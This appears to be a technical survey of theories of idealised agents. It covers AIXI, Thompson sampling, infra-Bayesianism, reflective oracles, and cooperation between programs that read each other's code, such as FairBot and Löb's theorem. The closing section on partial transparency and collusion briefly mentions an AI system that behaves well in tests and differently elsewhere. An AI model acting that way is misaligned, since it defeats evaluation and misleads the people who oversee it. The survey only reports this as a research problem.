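Always taking b gives a reward of 0.5, so the agent never tries a, and the probability it assigns to a being the good action stays at 0.1. If a does give 1, the agent will get half the reward it could have got, forever.

A more patient agent, with any γ above 8/9, would try a. But patience doesn't solve the problem when the agent must consider all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents a proof of this by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau. In its environment, one action gives a reward of 1/2, while another starts a walk without reward that lasts for almost all of the future the agent cares about. A Bayesian agent may take the walk several times, but each attempt gives up nearly all the reward it could have had, so it eventually stops for good. In some other environment, identical up to that moment,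 the neglected action leads to something better from then on, but the agent never finds out. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, explores more. In the version that Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, analyse, the agent does the following:

1. It picks one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs.
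2. It follows the policy that would be optimal in that environment for one effective horizon, which is long enough to cover nearly all the discounted future.
3. It updates on everything it has seen and starts again.

With γ = 0.8, the first 14 steps carry more than 95% of the weight, so an effective horizon could be 14 steps. Each time the agent in the example samples, it has a one-in-ten chance of picking the world where action a gives a reward of 1, so it will eventually try a. If the reward is 1, the agent keeps taking a. If the reward is 0, the agent may waste the 14 steps, but it won't try a again after that.

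Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero whenever the prior gives the true environment positive probability. A bad prior that meets this condition can only delay convergence, though there is no general bound on the delay.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. Suppose one of two actions leads to a reward of −1 forever and the other to +1, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. If it guesses wrong, every policy available to it afterwards earns −1, so its policy counts as optimal. Regret is a stricter standard because it measures the total reward lost compared with the best policy from the start. With Thompson sampling, the average regret per step falls towards zero only if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes.

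### Approximating an uncomputable agent

Evaluating ξ exactly requires knowing what every program eventually outputs, which no algorithm can determine in general. Leike shows that AIXI is even harder to compute. For some uncomputable quantities, there is a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one. No such program exists for AIXI's actions, because two actions can be so close in value that no finite computation determines which is better. If we accept any action whose value is within some small ε of the best, such a program does exist, but we can never be sure that it has finished revising.

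Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which limits programs to length l and to t steps of computation per action. It searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its policy's expected reward, then takes the action of the verified program with the highest estimate. Leike constructs a universal computer for which no program passes this check, leaving AIXItl with no program to follow. The construction uses Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system of the kind AIXItl uses for its proofs cannot prove its own consistency.

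### An agent outside its world

AIXI is like a person playing a video game. It sees the screen and presses the buttons, but nothing in the game can change how it chooses. The formula assumes this because it takes a maximum over actions at every future step, whatever has happened before. ξ can leave some probability that the percepts stop, which we may interpret as death, but it cannot represent an accident that leaves the agent alive and changes how it chooses.

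Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant made the best-known criticism of this picture in a 2018 essay on embedded agency. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, as people and computers are. It is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world, especially since that model would have to include the agent itself. It also has trouble working out what would happen if it acted differently, because its action is the output of a physical process that it may be able to predict. If it modifies itself or builds successors, it needs some assurance that they will pursue its goals. Its parts may also work against one another. Demski and Garrabrant regard these problems as gaps in our understanding of agency that more computing power would not fill.

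Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, accepts the questions but wants to answer them with AIXI's own mathematics. In his series of posts *AIXI Agent foundations*, he argues that informal claims about AIXI's failures should be made rigorous, and he expects that many of these failures can be repaired within the theory or never arise in practice.

His 2025 paper with Hutter tests this on the simplest way to embed AIXI. "Joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, so it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Each action is then evidence about which program is running the world. Most researchers assumed this agent would fail, but apparently nobody had proved it.

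Wyeth and Hutter consider a world in which every percept is a copy of the action before it. A person would notice this within a few steps, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy, because the complexity of the actions interferes with learning the simple rule.

A small change removes this failure. Solomonoff's prior leaves some probability unassigned because a program may stop producing output. If we rescale the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, joint AIXI comes to predict any deterministic computable environment correctly, whatever actions it takes. We don't yet know whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance. We also don't know whether the original joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequences itself, since the proof lets an adversary choose them.

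This is a fair example of what Wyeth's approach can do. It turned a vague complaint into a theorem, and the theorem pointed to a partial repair. Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of another variant, reflective AIXI, which uses an idealised device called a reflective oracle to reason about agents as powerful as itself. But they note that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what we can learn from it about an agent that improves itself. These results leave Demski and Garrabrant's concerns about successors and conflicting parts largely unaddressed.

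### Learning when no hypothesis is true

The guarantees for Bayesian agents, including those that use Thompson sampling, assume that the prior includes the true environment. This assumption can fail even for AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so a world that contains a second AIXI may lie outside the first one's prior. A real agent has a much smaller prior, which will nearly always exclude the true environment.

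The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has made this a central problem of her learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a general mathematical theory of agents and, eventually, at AI systems that are provably aligned with human wishes. She starts from AIXI and lists what it lacks. She objects that AIXI's prior favors worlds in which its own percepts have a short description. Physics is simple when we describe particles and fields, but a theory of the color at each point on someone's retina would be extremely complicated. She also objects that AIXI can value only what it observes, whereas a person may care about how many people have malaria, including people they will never hear of.

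Her approach to missing hypotheses is infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real one is anywhere in the set. It can therefore be precise about one part of the world and silent about the rest. The agent judges a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. When it is unsure which of several sets is right, it averages these worst cases:

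value of π = Σ w(Λ) · min E[U]

Here w(Λ) is the weight of the set Λ, and the minimum is over the distributions in Λ. We can think of this as a game against an opponent, nicknamed Murphy, who picks the distribution worst for the agent.

Consider the copying world in which joint AIXI failed. Every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent can represent. The hypothesis "even bits are copies" is the set of all distributions in which that holds, so it is true whatever the odd bits are. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong guess, and 0.6 for declining to guess. On even bits it guesses and earns 1. On odd bits the most it can guarantee by guessing is an average of 0.5, which it gets by guessing at random, so it declines and earns 0.6. Its average reward is therefore certain to be 0.8, even though it knows nothing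 about the odd bits.

But if all the odd bits happen to be 1, an agent with only this hypothesis will keep declining and lose 0.4 on each one. To do better, it needs a narrower hypothesis in its prior. The theory is meant to show that an agent can learn which hypotheses hold and earn at least as much as the true ones guarantee.

Several results of this kind now exist for restricted settings. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies repeated choices among a set of options and gives a learning algorithm with upper and lower bounds on its regret. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers a broader class of problems. In one of its examples, each state has a single recommended action, and the hypothesis makes no prediction about the others. It requires only that the recommended action's expected reward, plus a number that depends on the next state, be at least some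 constant. An agent could use such advice without a full model of its surroundings.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) directly compares the infra-Bayesian approach with standard methods. The infra-Bayesian rule optimises for worst cases, so an advantage there suggests that the method works as intended, but doesn't show how much reward it gives up in ordinary conditions. Computation is the larger obstacle. Kosoy is still looking for a prior that is rich enough to describe a world like ours and needs little enough computation for a real agent to use.

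## How optimal agents can predict one another

To choose the best policy against drone B, drone A must predict what B will do. But B chooses its policy by predicting what A will do, so A must predict B's prediction of A, which depends on B's prediction of A's prediction of B, and so on without end. Giving each drone a copy of the other's program wouldn't help, because if A ran B's program to see what it does, that program would run A's, which would run B's again, and neither would ever produce an action.

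Game theorists usually stop this regress by assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where every forecast is right and every strategy is a best response to the others. The assumption doesn't explain how the players got there. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of rock, paper, scissors. In equilibrium both players choose each option a third of the time, but a player whose opponent has usually shown rock has a good reason to play paper. A more convincing account would show that players who start with uncertain beliefs about one another can reach an equilibrium by learning from what they see.

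### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition under which agents learn to predict one another. Their players repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees what everyone did in every round, and starts with a prior over the others' possible strategies. Each player updates this prior by Bayes's rule and maximises its own expected payoff. The condition is that each player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Such a prior is said to contain a grain of truth.

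To see why this is enough, first suppose that B's real strategy is deterministic and that A's prior gives it a weight of 1/1000. Whenever B takes an action to which A gave a probability of 1/2 or less, Bayes's rule at least doubles the weight of the real strategy. No weight can exceed 1, so this can happen at most nine times. A similar argument covers strategies that randomise.

In the long run, every player forecasts the others accurately and plays a best response to its forecast. The result is close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy, given the others' actual strategies. The players don't have to know one another's payoffs or believe that the others are rational.

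*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the drones' version, the policy g₁₀ sends corrections on steps 1 to 9 and withholds them from step 10 on, or sooner if the other drone withholds first. There is a policy like this for every step, plus g∞, which never withholds first. Suppose each drone's prior covers exactly these policies.

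Once either drone has withheld, the other will withhold forever, so the best response is to withhold forever too. Before that, a drone only has to decide when to stop sending. A drone with a discount factor above 1/2 that was sure it faced g₁₀ would choose g₉, because it would earn 5 instead of 3 on step 9. Whatever a drone's prior, its best response is also on the list of policies. Each drone's prior therefore contains a grain of truth, and the two end up either cooperating forever or both withholding forever from some step on.

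The example can fail if we add tit-for-tat, the strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. A drone that has withheld may then find it worthwhile to start sending again, in case the other drone does the same. No policy on the list withholds first and then starts sending again, so this best response is not on the list, and the prior no longer has to contain a grain of truth.

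Enlarging the list further doesn't obviously help. There are too many possible strategies for a prior to give each one a positive probability. A prior can cover all the computable strategies, but the best response to a mixture of them all is generally not computable. A second AIXI may lie outside the first one's prior for the same reason. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose priors cover that set.

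### Why matching pennies is hard to learn

In matching pennies, two players, A and B, each show heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose randomly, with equal probability of heads and tails.

Suppose each player assumes that the other is tossing a biased coin, and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. If B has shown heads in six of the first ten rounds, A puts the chance of heads next time at 7/12, and its best response is to show heads for certain. B still expects A to toss a coin, although A's next action is already fixed. B's next action is fixed too, unless its own estimate is exactly 1/2. Each player's prior therefore includes every possible coin but leaves out the way its opponent actually chooses.

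In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) show that no prior, however clever, solves this for a version of the game that replaces the money with prizes. Neither player knows how much the other values the prizes. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips.

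Take players who care only about the current round. If A confidently expects tails from B, A will show tails. A good forecaster in B's position would expect that and show heads, so A's forecast would be wrong. Both players can therefore forecast well only if at least one of them is randomising. But a rational player randomises only when its two actions have exactly the same expected utility. Suppose B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. B will randomise only if

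0.127 u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink Coke) + 0.873 u(buy milkshake)

There is no reason for B's utilities to satisfy this equation. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so B could have reached only finitely many forecasts. If B's utilities are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy the equation for any of these forecasts is zero. So in every round, at least one player makes a bad forecast.

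The economist James Jordan had already used this kind of argument for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young extend it to players of any patience, which is harder because patient players might settle into elaborate patterns that are predictable but not random. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and, in every equilibrium, each player has some chance of playing each of its actions. Each payoff includes a small random amount, drawn before play begins, and each player sees only its own payoffs. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium. This holds for any prior and any way of learning from observed actions.

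In games like matching pennies, if each player responds to the other's past frequencies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach their equilibrium values. An outsider who recorded the games might therefore not notice that the players are not randomising and that they still mispredict each other.

The economist John Nachbar found another obstacle, which applies to Bayesian players in repeated games like this one. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise it, no set of strategies can have all of the following properties:

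- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The set also contains simple variations on its strategies, such as the same strategy with the two actions swapped.
- For every strategy in the set that randomises, there is a deterministic one in the set that takes only actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a strategy in the set that is close to a best response.

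Matching pennies shows how these properties conflict. Suppose A follows a deterministic strategy, and B works out what that strategy prescribes and shows the opposite. A loses every round. If A had learned to predict B and were playing a best response, it would win every round, so A either fails to predict or fails to respond well. A could avoid this by randomising evenly, since B could not then reliably show the opposite, but the third property rules that out.

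### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and the computer scientist Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle in 2015 to deal with programs that reason about one another. Each question to it is whether a program T, given an input x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. T can toss coins and consult the same oracle while it runs.

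The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. The oracle also has some freedom when a program may run forever. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes, the oracle can treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5, as long as it does so consistently.

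A program can include its own source code and use the oracle to contradict itself, which may seem to make such an oracle impossible. For example, a program could ask whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always output 1.

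Now suppose the oracle answers yes with probability r, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is less than 1/2, then 1 − r is greater than 1/2, and the rules require r = 1, which is a contradiction. If r is greater than 1/2, the rules require r = 0, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is r = 1/2, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

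This is in effect a game of matching pennies between the program and the oracle, and r = 1/2 is the equilibrium. The general proof that reflective oracles exist also resembles Nash's proof that equilibria exist, since both use a fixed-point theorem to show that some set of mutually dependent probabilities is consistent.

The random answers also limit how much anyone can learn from the oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that a program can't, in general, use reflective oracles to find out whether other programs ever finish, a classic question that no computer can settle.

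### A set of policies that contains its own best responses

The solution to the grain of truth problem is the set of all policies that a program can carry out using one fixed reflective oracle. This set includes every computable policy, since a program can ignore the oracle. We can show that it also contains best responses by considering one player, A, and assuming that A knows the game and the other players' programs.

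From A's point of view, the game and the other players together form a single environment, and a program with the oracle can calculate the probabilities in it to any precision. The program asks the oracle about the other players' programs, learns whether a probability is higher or lower than p, and varies p to narrow down the answer. Because it doesn't have to run those programs itself, it avoids the endless regress. It can then use the probabilities to estimate the value of each of A's actions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

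Estimates are not quite enough, because they can't settle very close cases, the same difficulty that arose with AIXI. Leike and colleagues therefore use the oracle once more. For actions a and b with values V(a) and V(b), they construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

A asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, then takes a if the answer is yes and b if it is no. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle is certain to answer yes. If the values are equal, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then optimal.

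Ties also produce the random choices in matching pennies. A chooses the better action, and when neither is better, the oracle's answer determines its choice, so A can act randomly without trying to be unpredictable. The oracle's answers must be consistent with every program that depends on them, including B's, so they are random in exactly the proportions that keep both players' forecasts correct.

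In any computable game where all the players know one another's programs, the same construction gives each player a policy that is optimal against the others. These policies would still be optimal after moves that no player will make.

Real players don't know one another's programs, so they need a prior over the whole set of programs. The 2016 paper showed that a Bayesian agent's mixture of all environments of this kind is also one of them, and concluded that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, report that this step was incomplete because the 2016 paper never constructed the set of strategies the theorem needs. The 2016 paper also wrongly claimed that every player must know the others are Bayesian.

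The theorem still needed a single policy that represents a player's uncertainty about an opponent and belongs to the set. A weighted average of all the policies, with more weight on simpler ones, may not qualify, because the usual simplicity weights add up to less than 1 and it is unclear whether any program could choose actions with the resulting probabilities, even with the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues instead use a program that consults the oracle about its own output. The resulting policy gives any sequence of actions at least as much probability as the weighted average does, which is all the theorem requires. They also extend the construction to games with more than two actions and to players with different sets of actions.

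With this prior, the theorem applies, so Bayesian players in any computable repeated game whose rules they know come to play close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, for every ε above zero. In matching pennies, players who care very little about the future come to choose heads or tails at random with roughly equal probability, although Bayesian reasoning doesn't require a player to randomise.

This is consistent with the impossibility results because the set lacks the third of Nachbar's properties. For instance, the set contains a policy that goes through a list of all programs and, at step t, does the opposite of what program t would most likely do. Every deterministic policy in the set is somewhere on the list, so this policy acts differently from each of them at some step.

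Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs drawn from a continuous range, whereas a program can only work with computable payoffs. The chance of drawing a computable number from such a range is zero, so both theorems can be true. Which theorem matters more for real agents is debatable. Any payoff that someone can specify exactly is computable, but an equilibrium that depends on exact ties between actions may not survive small errors in the calculation.

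### When the players don't know the game

Agents often have to learn the rules of a game as well as their opponents' habits. A grain of truth is then no longer enough to ensure that Bayesian agents learn to play well. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game or that there is another player. Agent 1 repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, while agent 2 always shows heads. Agent 1 wins when the pennies match, so it wins two thirds of the rounds. It could win all of them by always showing heads, and agent 2 could win all of them by repeatedly showing tails, tails, heads.

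Each agent has a dogmatic prior, of the kind that can trap AIXI, and never tries anything new because it expects any departure from its routine to go badly. Both priors also give the truth some probability, but the agents never collect the evidence that would raise it. An agent that knew the rules would not settle for winning a third of the rounds, since it could win half against any opponent by tossing a coin.

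Thompson sampling avoids the problem because it keeps exploring. The set of oracle-assisted policies includes the Thompson sampling policies, so each agent's prior can include the others. If all the agents use Thompson sampling, then for every ε above zero, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. This holds in every computable game, including games that never repeat, and the agents don't need to know how many others there are. The equilibrium is weaker than the one that fully informed agents reach, because an agent learns nothing about moves that nobody makes and may be badly wrong about what would follow them.

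The policies in these theorems are limit-computable, meaning that some program keeps revising its answers and eventually settles on the right ones. To approximate the oracle, the program works through a list of all possible questions. At stage k, it has provisional answers to the first k questions and runs the programs those questions mention for k steps. If the answers don't conflict with what those programs do, it goes on to the next question. If no way of continuing avoids a conflict, it goes back and changes an earlier answer.

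AIXI's exact actions are not even limit-computable, so in this respect an agent that shares its world with equals is easier to approximate than AIXI. But the program can never determine whether its current answer is final, so nobody could build a working drone this way. The convergence theorems have a similar weakness because they give no useful bound on how long the agents need to reach an equilibrium.

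All the players must also use the same reflective oracle, a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. Many different oracles are valid. If a program never outputs anything, one valid oracle may treat it as outputting 1 with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2. Players with different oracles could therefore make different forecasts from the same evidence and the same prior. The theory ends the regress by assuming that all players already rely on one consistent set of answers.

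Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that players in general share an oracle. They suggest that the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, for the parts of a single mind, or for an agent predicting its own behavior. The results show that equally powerful Bayesian agents can model one another without contradiction, but they do not explain how rivals who have never met would come to share an oracle.

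Even agents that satisfy every assumption may end up in an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. Leike notes that two agents using Thompson sampling may not cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting forever is also a Nash equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance. The two drones could withhold their corrections forever and earn 1 a round instead of 3. Each would withhold because it perfectly predicted that the other would do the same.

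## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

The two drones withhold their corrections because neither can make its choice depend on what the other will do. Their owners could change this by letting each drone read the other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs its own player's action. The payoffs are the same as before, and the players meet only once.

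A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. The simplest cooperative example uses CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and each owner gets 3. If one owner submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the owner who switched gets at most 1. Withholding was dominant in the original game because the other drone's action stayed the same whatever this one did. In the program game, changing one program can change the other's action.

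Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can support a wide range of outcomes in any game, provided the players can reach the outcome with independent strategies and each gets at least as much as the others could hold it to. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that these equilibria are extremely fragile. If one firm's programmer adds a comment to the code or writes it in another language, the two firms' programs will defect against each other even though they behave identically.

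### FairBot and Löb's theorem

If each program ran the other's code, the endless regress would return. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which instead searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Its proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so these axioms are enough to reason about what a program will output or whether a proof exists.

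An opponent cannot exploit FairBot, meaning that FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and no such proof exists if that program defects. This assumes only that Peano arithmetic proves nothing false about the programs.

When two FairBots meet, both proof searches succeed and both programs cooperate. This outcome is harder to predict, and most people expect both searches to fail because each FairBot needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

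The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem is:

If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove □φ → φ only if it can also prove φ. This may seem surprising, since we believe that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. But if it could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis.

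Now let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". The proof that they cooperate has four steps:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if A has a proof, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Putting these together, □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. Peano arithmetic can prove everything up to this point from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".

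Since the proof exists, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem is the surprising step, and its proof is short. Gödel's methods give a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". Suppose ψ has a proof. Then "if ψ has a proof, then φ" also has one, and so does "ψ has a proof", because Peano arithmetic can verify any particular proof. Combining these gives a proof of φ. Peano arithmetic can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ. By assumption it also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so Peano arithmetic proves ψ. It can then prove □ψ, and φ follows.

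Whether the programs cooperate depends on what they try to prove. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with the two actions swapped.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues in two steps that a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium. First, the programs cooperate with each other, by Löb's theorem. Second, neither owner gains by switching programs, because an owner could get 5 only by defecting against a FairBot that cooperates, and a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots can be written in different languages and can even use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms can prove everything the argument requires.

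Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot cooperates and gets 3, though it could safely defect and get 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates. The second proof requires an additional axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects, we have to show that its search for a proof that the opponent cooperates fails, and in an inconsistent system every such search would succeed.

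### How long the search must be

The original FairBot might search forever. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to k symbols and defects if it finds none, so it always finishes. Two copies can cooperate only if a proof of their cooperation fits within k symbols.

A proof that followed the regress, with one program proving that the other proves that the first proves something, would never fit. The Löb argument avoids this by using a general statement about all values of k and filling in the particular value at the end. The proof's length grows much more slowly than k, because writing k takes few symbols. For example, 10¹⁰⁰ has only 333 binary digits. The proof therefore fits once k is large enough, and the programs cooperate.

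This argument needs a limit on how much longer a proof becomes when the system has to verify it internally. Levine reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis the same month.

Levine's September 2026 survey lists the size of the budget as an open problem. Nobody has given an explicit threshold above which two copies of FairBot cooperate in a specific proof system, and nobody knows whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions. More generally, Levine asks how long the shortest proof of φ can be if the proof of □φ → φ has k symbols. With a polynomial bound and explicit constants, a programmer would know how large a budget to allow.

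Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since filled in part of this. They specify a concrete system based on Peano arithmetic and prove that the number of symbols needed to verify an ℓ-symbol proof inside it is at most a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. This shows that a threshold exists, but they don't calculate it, and it could be enormous. Suppose the argument only had to verify a proof of log₂ k symbols. Ignoring constants, the upper bound of (log₂ k)¹⁶ symbols stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper bound. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with k, so an exhaustive search would be infeasible even if k were only a few hundred symbols.

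Duclaux and colleagues therefore work out what the programs do without running them. Their theory is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of its 159,000 lines in about two months. Because Lean checks the proofs, it doesn't matter who wrote them, but people still have to judge whether the ten basic definitions describe the intended game.

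One result settles an open problem about FairBot and CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in this system gives another valid proof of the same length. FairBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that FairBot defects, which is the same statement with everything swapped. With equal budgets, therefore, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though FairBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate. So both fail, and FairBot defects while CupodBot cooperates.

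Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own budget, that another program's search fails. Such a proof may require a larger budget than the search itself, and how much larger is an unsolved question in logic.

### Running the opponent's code

A program that simulates its opponent doesn't need to find proofs about it, which may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. But two such programs could simulate each other forever. To prevent this, Oesterheld's version of FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's code and cooperates if the simulated opponent does.

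When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another unless it stops, which it does with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, the chain is nine simulations long on average, and the chance that it exceeds 50 is about 0.5%. It ends with a program that cooperates immediately. The program that simulated it therefore cooperates too, and so on back to the start, so two such programs always cooperate. However, a program that always defects exploits this one a tenth of the time. The defector earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average, much less than the 3 it could earn by cooperating.

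This method fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others unless it stops, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, and the total can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it removes enough numbers from the start of the sequence to give the other programs lower counts than its own, then simulates them with the rest. The counts fall with every level of simulation, so the process must end. If the programs also store results they have already computed, the expected running time is finite.

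The simulations work like a repeated game that may end after any round. The programs can respond to what happened in earlier rounds, and none can tell whether it is the real program or a simulation. Cooper and colleagues prove that when all the programs read the same random sequence, the programs can support any outcome that gives every player more than the others could force it down to.

This fails if each program has its own random sequence. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces to share. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects against two cooperators gets 14 and leaves them nothing. Two pirates who both hire a lawyer can enforce a split of 9 each, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

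Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that is fixed within each other pirate's simulations but drawn independently for each of them and for the real game. Each of the other two programs then simulates a defection with probability 3/4. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting, he gets about 10.66. He does better than 10 either way, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. If the programs share a sequence of random numbers, they can avoid this by punishing anyone who uses private ones. Cooper and colleagues also show that, without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot support every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which outcomes they can support is still unknown.

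### Confidence before a proof is available

A proof search gives only a yes or a no. An agent with little time to read an unfamiliar program might do better with a probability that the program will cooperate. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much here, because it assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. The agent has the program's full code, and the program's behavior follows from that code, so the theory treats the agent as already knowing what the program will do.

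Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is one way to assign such probabilities. Each day, as a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems, a logical inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for every arithmetical sentence, as if the sentence were a share that pays 1 if it is true. The prices must prevent any trader that computes its trades in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount from making unlimited profits.

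The condition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. Suppose the inductor kept pricing both sentences and their negations at 0.4. A trader could buy a sentence and its negation for 0.8, be sure of receiving 1, and repeat this with new sentences forever. The sum of the two prices must therefore approach 1. If the sentence is "this program cooperates with me", its price is a degree of confidence that improves as the deductions continue.

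A drone could cooperate whenever this price is above 0.9, but it would lose FairBot's protection, since some of the programs it trusted would defect. The condition also limits profits only in the long run, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a single price on the day the drone has to act.

### Partial transparency and collusion

All these methods work only if each player can read the program its opponent will actually run. If a firm can publish one program and install another, the published code doesn't commit it to anything. AI systems often have much less information about each other than these methods require, perhaps only that they come from the same company.

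Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over which program it faces. They prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, reading code doesn't change the outcomes of equilibria in which players don't randomise. The drones would then withhold again. A system that behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere causes this problem when others can only test it.

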